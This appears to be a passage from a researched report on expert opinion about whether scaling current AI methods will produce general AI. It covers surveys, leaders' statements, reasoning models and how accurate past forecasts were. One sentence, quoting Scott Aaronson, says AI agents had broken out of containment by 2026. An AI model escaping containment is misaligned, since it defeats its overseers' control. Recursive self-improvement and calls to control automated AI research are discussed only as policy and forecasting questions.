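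The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of the participants were found through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Others were chosen because they had written about self-improving AI or taken part in workshops on related topics, so the academics had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. The researchers also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the interviews into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". With seven people in one group and nine in the other, reclassifying two would noticeably change the results.

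The interviews and the large surveys could both be accurate if staff at frontier companies are unusually confident and the rest of industry thinks much as academics do. Confidence may also vary by country. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications and making money. If that is typical, the confidence attributed to industry may be limited to a few American companies.

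### What company leaders say

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given one of the fullest defences of scaling by a company leader. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed what he called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he had written down in 2017. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients: computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, a goal that remains useful as training grows, and numerical stability, which keeps large training runs from going wrong. He said that reinforcement learning was now improving with scale just as pretraining had.

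Amodei gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories. The rest came from doubt about tasks where success is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He thought models' skills were already carrying over from checkable tasks to these, but was not certain they would carry over fully.

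He defines scaling broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, because the hypothesis covers different training goals. An academic might count the training behind reasoning models as a new method. Some of the apparent gap between leaders and academics may come from defining scaling differently.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a January 2025 blog post called "Reflections" that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. This implied that AGI was near, but not that scaling alone would produce it. In November 2023, he had told an audience at the Cambridge Union that AGI would need another breakthrough beyond larger language models. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, between the two statements, and Altman may have come to think that reasoning models were the breakthrough. If so, he could have been confident in 2025 without ever having believed that scaling the methods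 of 2023 was enough.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on its podcast in December 2025 that the company put about half of its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to require both. He would therefore probably say that scaling current approaches is not enough, even though he runs one of the companies that scale the most.

Meta had people on both sides. In 2025, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed scaling up language models as a route to human-level AI, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed that superintelligence was "in sight". Gizmodo reported that year that Meta was spending billions of dollars pursuing it.

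The gap between the leaders' dates and the LEAP panel's is much larger than the gap between the panel's industry staff and its computer scientists. Murphy and colleagues report that the leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejected. On this evidence, a chief executive's forecast is unlikely to represent the views of most people who work in the industry.

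### Why company staff might be more confident

Many people suspect that money is the reason. AI companies need investors, and their employees often own shares that would be worth far more if scaling succeeded. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies have to raise about another $20 billion every year, and that doing so depends on managing investors' expectations.

This is a good reason to discount leaders' public statements, but it explains less of what company researchers said in the interviews. They spoke anonymously, so they could not have raised money by sounding confident, though they could still have persuaded themselves of a convenient belief. LeCun publicly doubted an approach in which his employer, Meta, was investing heavily. At the end of 2025, he left to found a company based on his alternative, which gave him a financial interest in doubting the earlier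 approach.

How leaders spend money is some check on what they say, but the evidence from Anthropic is ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was spending more cautiously on computing than the largest technology firms because Amodei thought even a slight miscalculation could ruin it. This caution could mean that he doubts his own forecasts. It could also mean that he is sure general AI is coming but unsure when, since a company that borrows to prepare for a boom in 2028 can go bankrupt if the boom comes in 2030.

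Company staff may also know more, because they use models before the public does and see unpublished experiments. A researcher who used to work at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that first-hand experience of how fast AI had improved was a large part of the difference. The researcher said that people inside the companies could remember arguments from two or four years earlier that had turned out to be false.

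If unpublished results were the main cause of the disagreement, academics should catch up once the models come out. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 after about six months of safety work and testing, which is too short a delay to explain a lasting disagreement. But the delay could grow. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

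Knowing about a better model is also limited evidence that scaling will produce general AI, because people who doubt scaling expect better models too. An employee who has seen next year's model knows how much it has improved, but may know no more than a professor about whether models will still lack some essential ability five years later. The four former company staff had also seen unpublished work, and their views were mixed. However, this is a very small sample, and they may have left because they had doubts, or their knowledge may have been out of date.

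Academic and industry researchers may also differ because people choose employers who share their views. Suppose 50 university researchers believe in scaling and 50 doubt it. Companies then hire 20 of the believers and five of the doubters. Now 80% of company researchers believe in scaling, compared with 40% of those still in universities, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything.

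Participants told Field and colleagues that committed believers often leave academia for frontier companies. These moves don't make the believers wrong, since some may have doubted scaling until the evidence persuaded them and then moved to work on it. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to question the same people before and after they changed jobs. LEAP follows its members for years and could do this, but few of its 339 experts are likely to move from academia to a frontier company.

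Academics have a stake in the question too. A university can rarely afford to train a very large model, so a professor's influence depends on ideas that work with little computing power. If scaling is enough, much of that work may seem unimportant. Academics also face social pressure. One professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise an idea can appear not to know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who talks about AI rapidly improving itself risks being thought a crackpot.

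However, academics' caution also comes from experience, because AI researchers have made grand promises for decades and often failed to keep them. And an academic can favour methods that use huge amounts of computing power while doubting language models. One example is Richard Sutton, whose essay "The bitter lesson" is a standard argument for relying on computation. Patel, who had interviewed him, described him as a sceptic about language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet.

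Amodei replied that the exercises are not meant to teach every skill separately. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text did poorly on other kinds, and began to generalise only when developers trained them on text from across the internet. He expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning covers more kinds of task. He accepted that models need far more data than people do and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it would not matter. His disagreement with Sutton is about how far learning on one set of tasks carries over to others, and need not depend on who employs them.

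Academic and industry researchers both have interests at stake and face social pressure, so pointing this out does little to show who is right. Of the possible explanations for their disagreement, only inside knowledge would give outsiders a reason to trust company staff more, and that knowledge is most useful for judging the next model or two.

### Changing the mix in the AAAI survey

Some arithmetic shows how much a gap between employers could matter to the AAAI's result. Academics made up 67% of respondents, corporate researchers 19% and everyone else 14%. Suppose that only 40% of the corporate researchers doubted scaling, and that the "everyone else" group matched the overall figure of 76%. If A is the share of academics who doubted it, then

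0.67 × A + 0.19 × 40% + 0.14 × 76% = 76%

which makes A about 86%. In a survey with equal numbers of academics and corporate researchers, and nobody else, the share of doubters would be halfway between 86% and 40%, or about 63%. The majority would be smaller, but it would still be a majority.

The 40% is invented, so it is worth trying other values.

| Corporate researchers who doubt scaling (assumed) | Academics who doubt scaling (implied) | Doubters in an equal mix |
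|---|---|---|
| 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 81% | 70% |
| 40% | 86% | 63% |
| 20% | 92% | 56% |
| 0% | 98% | 49% |

In a sample split equally between academic and corporate researchers, those who doubt scaling would lose their majority only if almost no corporate researchers doubted it. That is hard to believe of a group that could include people like LeCun. If 40% of corporate researchers doubted scaling, corporate researchers as a whole would have to make up more than about 78% of the sample before doubters became a minority.

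This calculation assumes that the people who answered the AGI questions had the same mix of employers as all the survey's respondents, which may be wrong because respondents chose their own topics. The calculation also can't correct for non-response bias within each group. For example, confident company researchers may have ignored the survey more often than doubtful ones.

Even if the AAAI published the real breakdown of answers by sector, it would be imprecise. If between 147 and 261 people answered the AGI questions, only about 28 to 50 of them were corporate researchers. A result of 40% from so few people would have a margin of error of 14 to 18 percentage points. Most of them may also have worked outside frontier companies. Reweighting the survey can't recover the opinions of people who train the largest models, because the AAAI did not report how many of them took part.

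## How opinion moved after reasoning models

The reasoning models of late 2024 gave researchers a reason to change their minds about scaling. No known poll has measured the effect directly by asking similar groups of researchers, before and after those models appeared, whether scaling current methods is enough to produce general AI. There are polls on related questions, and a few well-known people have explained why they changed their minds or kept their views.

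### Where the surveys fall

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, but it hid the model's full reasoning from users and published little about the training. Outsiders could study a reasoning model in detail after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. An academic who answered a survey in the autumn of 2024 could have known that o1 existed without knowing much about how it worked.

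Two polls came shortly before o1, one at a workshop on AGI in May 2024 and the other a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran that summer. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. That question covered AGI reached by any method, at any date.

| Survey | When people answered | Subject of the question |
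|---|---|---|
| Language researchers | May–June 2022 | Whether scaling existing techniques would solve any important language problem |
| Grace and colleagues, for AI Impacts | October 2023 | When machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Workshop on AGI | May 2024 | When AGI will arrive |
| University College London | June–July 2024 | Whether AI research will inevitably lead to AGI |
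| AAAI | Unknown, probably between summer 2024 and early 2025 | Whether scaling current approaches will produce AGI |
| Interviews by Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Whether there is a clear path to automating AI research |
| LEAP, Waves 1 and 8 | Summer 2025 and April–May 2026 | AI's importance by 2040; in Wave 8, also when AGI will arrive |

Only the 2022 survey of language researchers and the AAAI survey asked whether scaling would be enough, and they are too different to show whether opinion changed between them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same people more than once and found that they came to expect AI to be slightly more important, but its panel began after both reasoning models were released.

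Researchers' timelines were already getting shorter before reasoning models became widely known, with AI Impacts recording its 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues also report that forecasts on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five, even for definitions of AGI that include robotics. If a future survey finds that researchers expect AGI sooner than they did in 2023, it will be hard to say how much of the change reasoning models caused.

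### A workshop poll in May 2024

*How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll of researchers who attended a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Of the 138 respondents, 37% put AGI more than 20 years away. Nearly everyone expected AGI eventually, so most of the others must have expected it by 2044.

With so few responses, chance alone could move the 37% by about eight percentage points either way. The choice of audience probably affected the result more. People who attend a workshop on AGI presumably take the idea more seriously than other conference attendees, yet more than a third of them still thought AGI was decades off.

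Feng and colleagues suggest reasons for the respondents' answers. Those who expected AGI within a year or two might think that existing systems need only incremental improvement. Those who expected it to take more than 20 years might be sceptical about "the current general approach to AI", or think that the field still lacks some fundamental understanding. These are guesses, because the poll covered only when respondents expected AGI, and someone who trusts scaling completely can still expect AGI to take decades.

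The speakers differed even more than the audience. Yoshua Bengio thought AGI could be anywhere from a few years to a few decades away. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in language models, gave it a 50% chance by 2050. She expected AI based on scale to be impressive but to have blind spots, because it depends heavily on data. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, set a very high bar for AGI, saying it might take more than 100 years if it has to be able to propose theories like general relativity. But he also argued that neural networks can in principle learn an enormous range of things, because they favour simple patterns and real-world data is full of them.

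Feng and colleagues also listed the hurdles they considered the biggest remaining. One was "system two" thinking, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Another was that the way AI learns from huge datasets falls short of how people learn.

o1 came out four months after the workshop and went a long way toward clearing the first hurdle. It did much less about the second (in 2026 Dario Amodei still accepted that models need far more data than people do). Now consider a researcher at the workshop who doubted scaling because language models could not deliberate. Did o1 prove this person right, by supplying something that had been missing, or wrong, by showing that language models could deliberate after all?

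### Did reasoning models confirm scaling or refute it?

There is a good case that reasoning models confirmed the argument for scaling. They used the same kind of neural networks as earlier models, and much of their improvement came from using more computing power. On this view, OpenAI had found another way to use computing power, and adding more still gave better results.

Doubters, by contrast, can argue that more pretraining would never have had the same effect as reinforcement learning, and that developers added a new method because they needed one. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote. Because people seldom publish their false starts, the model gets little practice at noticing a mistake and backing out of it. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the right answer, however the model reaches it.

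The training method behind reasoning models was only partly new. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to master Go by 2016, and OpenAI had used it, with human ratings as the reward, to make ChatGPT more helpful. The new part came in 2024, when OpenAI applied it on a large scale to long chains of written reasoning.

Two researchers can agree about how AGI will be reached and still answer a survey differently. Suppose that in July 2024 Lena and Omar both believed that pretraining alone would never reach AGI, that reinforcement learning for reasoning was essential, and that scaling up the two together would reach AGI in about 2035. A pollster asked them whether scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Lena said yes, because neural networks and reinforcement learning were both already in use, and later advances would be more of the same. Omar said no, because the models available that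 summer did not reason in this way and larger versions of them wouldn't have either. Neither was mistaken, because they defined "current approaches" differently.

In mid-2024, Omar told a pollster that scaling current methods would not be enough to produce general AI. When the pollster asks again in 2026, he says it would be, because current methods now include reinforcement learning for reasoning. Both answers can be true, since they are about different methods. A journalist who saw only the two answers would probably report that Omar had changed his mind about scaling.

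A switch from yes to no is more informative than a switch from no to yes. M₂ contains everything in M₁, so anyone who thought M₁ was enough should think M₂ is enough too. A researcher who said yes in 2024 and no in 2026 has changed their mind about the methods, the supply of chips or what counts as AGI.

Because of this asymmetry, the share who say scaling is enough could rise over time without anyone changing their view of what AGI requires. Suppose that in 2024, out of 100 researchers, 25 think existing methods need nothing new, 20 think they need exactly one more ingredient, and 55 think they need at least two. Only the first 25 say scaling is enough. If reasoning models then come out and the group of 20 decide that these supply the missing ingredient, 45 of the 100 will say scaling is enough the next time they are asked.

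Reasoning models could also have made people more doubtful that scaling current methods is enough. "AGI, ASI, A*I", a post on the website of the mathematician John D. Cook, recalls that some people felt something more was needed around the time of GPT-4. Reasoning models and tool use followed. The post asks where the field would be if everyone had said three years ago that it needed nothing else. Anyone persuaded by this might well expect the next stage to need something new as well.

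The same history is somewhat encouraging for optimists, though, because OpenAI released o1 only 18 months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. If someone finds a missing ingredient every year or two, scaling could be insufficient without delaying AGI much.

Pollsters could avoid much of the confusion by naming the methods. They could ask one question about scaling pretraining alone and another about scaling pretraining together with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Lena and Omar would answer no to the first and yes to the second. Even with clearer wording, researchers across the field would still disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

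### People who explained their views

Ilya Sutskever doubts that scaling current methods will be enough to produce general AI. He helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, which he left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. In late 2025, more than a year after reasoning models became available, he said he did not think it was true that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed".

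A hundredfold increase in computing power cuts pretraining loss by about a fifth (100^−0.050 ≈ 0.79), according to the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. Sutskever can accept that figure and still doubt that such an improvement would transform anything, though he gave no date in his remark. He also has an interest in the matter, since his young company cannot easily outspend OpenAI on chips and has more to gain if ideas count for more.

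In 2009, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to a talk that Feng and colleagues summarise. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

Legg may seem to have barely moved in 17 years, but a forecaster who learned nothing in that time should have become much more pessimistic about 2028, because most of the years in which AGI could have arrived had passed without it. Suppose that in 2009 he had spread his 50% evenly over the 19 years to the end of 2027, which is about 2.6 percentage points a year. By the end of 2026, only the last 2.6 points would be left, against 50 for "later or never". The chance of AGI before 2028 would then be

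2.6 ÷ (2.6 + 50) = 5%

He probably thought the later years were likelier than the early ones, which would make the figure higher. But even if he had placed 20 of his 50 percentage points on 2027 alone, the figure would have been only 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. To reach 65%, he must have seen much that encouraged him, or else "Minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2009. He doesn't say in either forecast which methods he expects to succeed, and his company divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, according to Demis Hassabis.

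Dwarkesh Patel moved much further. He is a podcaster, not a researcher, so his views don't represent the field's, but he has interviewed many of its leading figures and explains his reasons. In the summer of 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thought it would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest.

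Patel changed his mind over about three months, partly by debating the question and partly by watching AI advance in subjects where a computer can check the answer, especially mathematics. He argues that AI will advance similarly in AI research, and that automating this research will squeeze a great deal of progress into a single year. He cites a study by METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic, as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development.

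Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel made clear that he still thought current methods were missing something. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. He said that people who look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong".

Those positions are consistent if a model can be excellent at AI research without being able to learn a new job as a person does. A research model can run an experiment, check the score and try again, and might discover the kind of learning it lacks. Patel's forecast moved by years, but he could still say that AGI needs a new method, so his view on whether scaling current methods is enough may not have changed.

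Ege Erdil, a researcher known for expecting slower progress, also seems to have moved his dates earlier. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared in a podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. By the time of a debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That is about 15 years earlier than the podcast title literally implies, but a title is not a careful forecast, and AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone.

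In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that the two debaters, Erdil and Kokotajlo, held closer views than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil predicted that AI in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

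These are all claims about timing. The 2025 episode includes one argument for a long wait that has little to do with whether current methods work. The argument is that more horsepower was only one part of the Industrial Revolution, which also involved changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the growth of cities. Very smart AI systems would likewise be one part of a much larger transition.

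### When AI does the research

Patel's change of mind depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one. Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently. He thinks it is plausible now because the best systems can write programs, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently for long periods. He adds that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about its consequences.

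The leading companies now aim to automate AI development. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that making models better at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority there. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 1,171 employees of such companies, including Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. It asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

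The statement says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that the effect on progress is hard to predict. Researchers could sign it whatever they thought of today's methods, if only as a precaution. The post on Cook's website quotes John Schulman, one of the signatories, as saying that "it's hard to know what we need".

Stephanie Chan, another signatory, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, however often she updated her predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster should sometimes be surprised by slow progress too. If nearly all the surprises come from fast progress, the forecasts were too cautious even after each update. Her experience fits Henry Kautz's remark that even researchers' perceptions lag behind the technology.

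The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspects that some people are not changing their views at all. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago he and his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic if AI agents broke out of containment or AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. By September 2026 he thought those signs had appeared. He complains of a "shell game" in which people name a feat that would change their minds, watch AI perform it, and then name another.

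Some doubts about scaling do look like this, but others are reasonable, because people usually choose a feat as a sign of some broader ability. Someone who said in 2020 that producing a famous proof would show general intelligence may have assumed that only a mind able to do most other things could produce one. If a system then finds the proof but cannot learn an office job, that person can reasonably conclude that the test was a bad one. The conclusion is less convincing from someone who has already drawn it about five tests. Aaronson is arguing about how seriously to take AI, and makes no claim about whether current methods are sufficient for general AI.

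### What a wish to slow down reveals

By late 2026, researchers' views on policy were making more news than their views on scaling. In a survey covered that November, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle saw this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

Opinion may well have shifted since the earlier surveys, but the size of the shift is unknown. In the University College London survey in 2024, according to Tech Brew, four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% wanted to push ahead. Most respondents to the AAAI survey opposed a pause in research. Slowing the most advanced projects is a much milder step than pausing research, so someone could consistently support the first and oppose the second. The three surveys also reached different people.

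Support for a slowdown is an even weaker guide to what researchers think of current methods. One person may want to slow down because they expect scaling to produce AGI within three years. Another may think scaling will stall well short of AGI but worry about what today's agents can already do to computer networks. A third may fear that automated research will discover what current methods lack before anyone is ready for it. A firm believer in scaling may want to go faster, hoping to cure diseases sooner. To tell these people apart, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents whether they support a slowdown and whether they think current methods are enough for AGI, then publish how the two answers correlate.

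## How well experts have forecast AI progress

Most of the forecasts described so far concern dates that are still years away. But researchers and forecasters have also predicted test scores, contest results and company revenues, and many of those outcomes are now known. When they misjudged AI's abilities, they usually guessed too low, though there were clear exceptions.

### The 2022 tournament

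Between June and October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting contest on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In September 2025 the organisers scored the first 38 of the contest's 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. For four questions about AI, the institute calculated the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

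| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

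Events with a 25% chance happen often, so none of the experts' first three forecasts looks bad by itself, but all four together look worse. If the results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. The results were not independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

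Experts and superforecasters did not consistently underestimate technological progress. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

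Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that the trend would continue.

### Programming tests and longer tasks

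The institute's later panel, LEAP, has made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

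The error is smaller than it sounds because the hard set contained only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the article. By that count, GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant about two. When the panel answered, four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Still, the experts had expected this gain to take years, and it happened within weeks.

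In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview.

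Progress would have had to almost stop for the rest of 2026 for the experts' median to be right. METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the 80% figure would pass 3.4 hours before the end of May and reach about 12 hours by the end of December. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as both fast-improving and harder to measure.

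METR's task lengths are uncertain because its estimates of how long people take come from limited numbers of human attempts, and sometimes from guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would make the tasks AI can complete 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the same analysis, so METR's data are a better check on forecasts of how fast AI will improve than on forecasts of the level it will reach. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

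Even people who follow AI progress closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, when the best model succeeded about half the time on five-hour software tasks, Ajeya Cotra forecast that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra had added a few in case progress was speeding up. In February, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the year would end above 100 hours.

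### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between 18 August and 15 September that year, 277 LEAP experts estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the remaining six (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

| By | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
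|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

A tenth of the experts gave AI at most a 10% chance by 2040, and another tenth gave it at least a 95% chance.

In their written explanations, most of the experts who gave high probabilities thought that incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially if the models worked with mathematicians and with tools such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that language models were the wrong kind of system. Several called for "entirely new architectures", and some wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". That expert thought it could get new results by applying known techniques,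 but only results that leading mathematicians would find very easy.

The first of the six remaining problems was solved within a year. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, a Lean library of 17 million lines, with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the logic.

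AI clearly did enough to count as substantial assistance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Alpöge says that he steered the work toward a promising combination of two ideas and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

The median expert had therefore left a 40% chance that this would not happen within 15 years, and it happened in about one. The forecasts for 2027 are harder to judge because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before awarding a prize, and it took more than seven years to award the only one it has given. Many of the experts who gave low numbers said the two-year wait made the earlier dates almost impossible, whatever AI could do. A solution from autumn 2026 cannot win before autumn 2028, so someone forecasting the award could reasonably have given 2027 a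 tiny chance. The wait does much less to justify a low forecast for 2040.

The result should shift trust from the experts who thought it least likely to those who thought it most likely. Suppose that in 2025 you had equal trust in two experts, one who gave it a 95% chance of happening by 2040 and one who gave it 10%. The first expert's probability was 9.5 times the second's, so you should now think it about 90% likely that the first had the better understanding of AI and mathematics.

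Other forecasts were further out. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Users of Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035 just before it appeared, and as recently as July 2026 they had expected it in the 2040s. (Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.)

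Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made the closest forecast. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would solve it within a year or a year and a half. His date was off by about two months, but OpenAI solved the problem rather than Google DeepMind.

### Forecasts that were too high or about right

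AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. The research organisation Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts set the baseline of 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
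| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

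(The starting scores include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced before about two-thirds of the participants answered.)

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact. Participants overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where AI made only a little over half of the predicted gain, and underestimated it on Cybench. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but that score was later corrected to 72.6%, which made the forecast almost 13 points too low.

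Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Participants underestimated revenue but greatly overestimated public concern about technology.

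These participants were not typical of AI researchers. AI Digest found most of them through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The wider field might not have forecast the benchmarks as well. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, are among the keenest believers in fast progress. They did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

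Before the summer of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case that by August AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it did not. Even in January 2026, the longest tasks on which AI succeeded half the time were those that take a person about five hours. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but the jump that Greenblatt had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring did not happen.

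Few of the dates by which company leaders predicted general AI have passed. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". At the end of 2025, the best model that METR had tested failed at about half of the software tasks that take a competent engineer five hours, so Musk was wrong on any ordinary reading. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That had not happened by November 2026, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the results useful, but his prediction has another year left.

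### From early results to sufficiency

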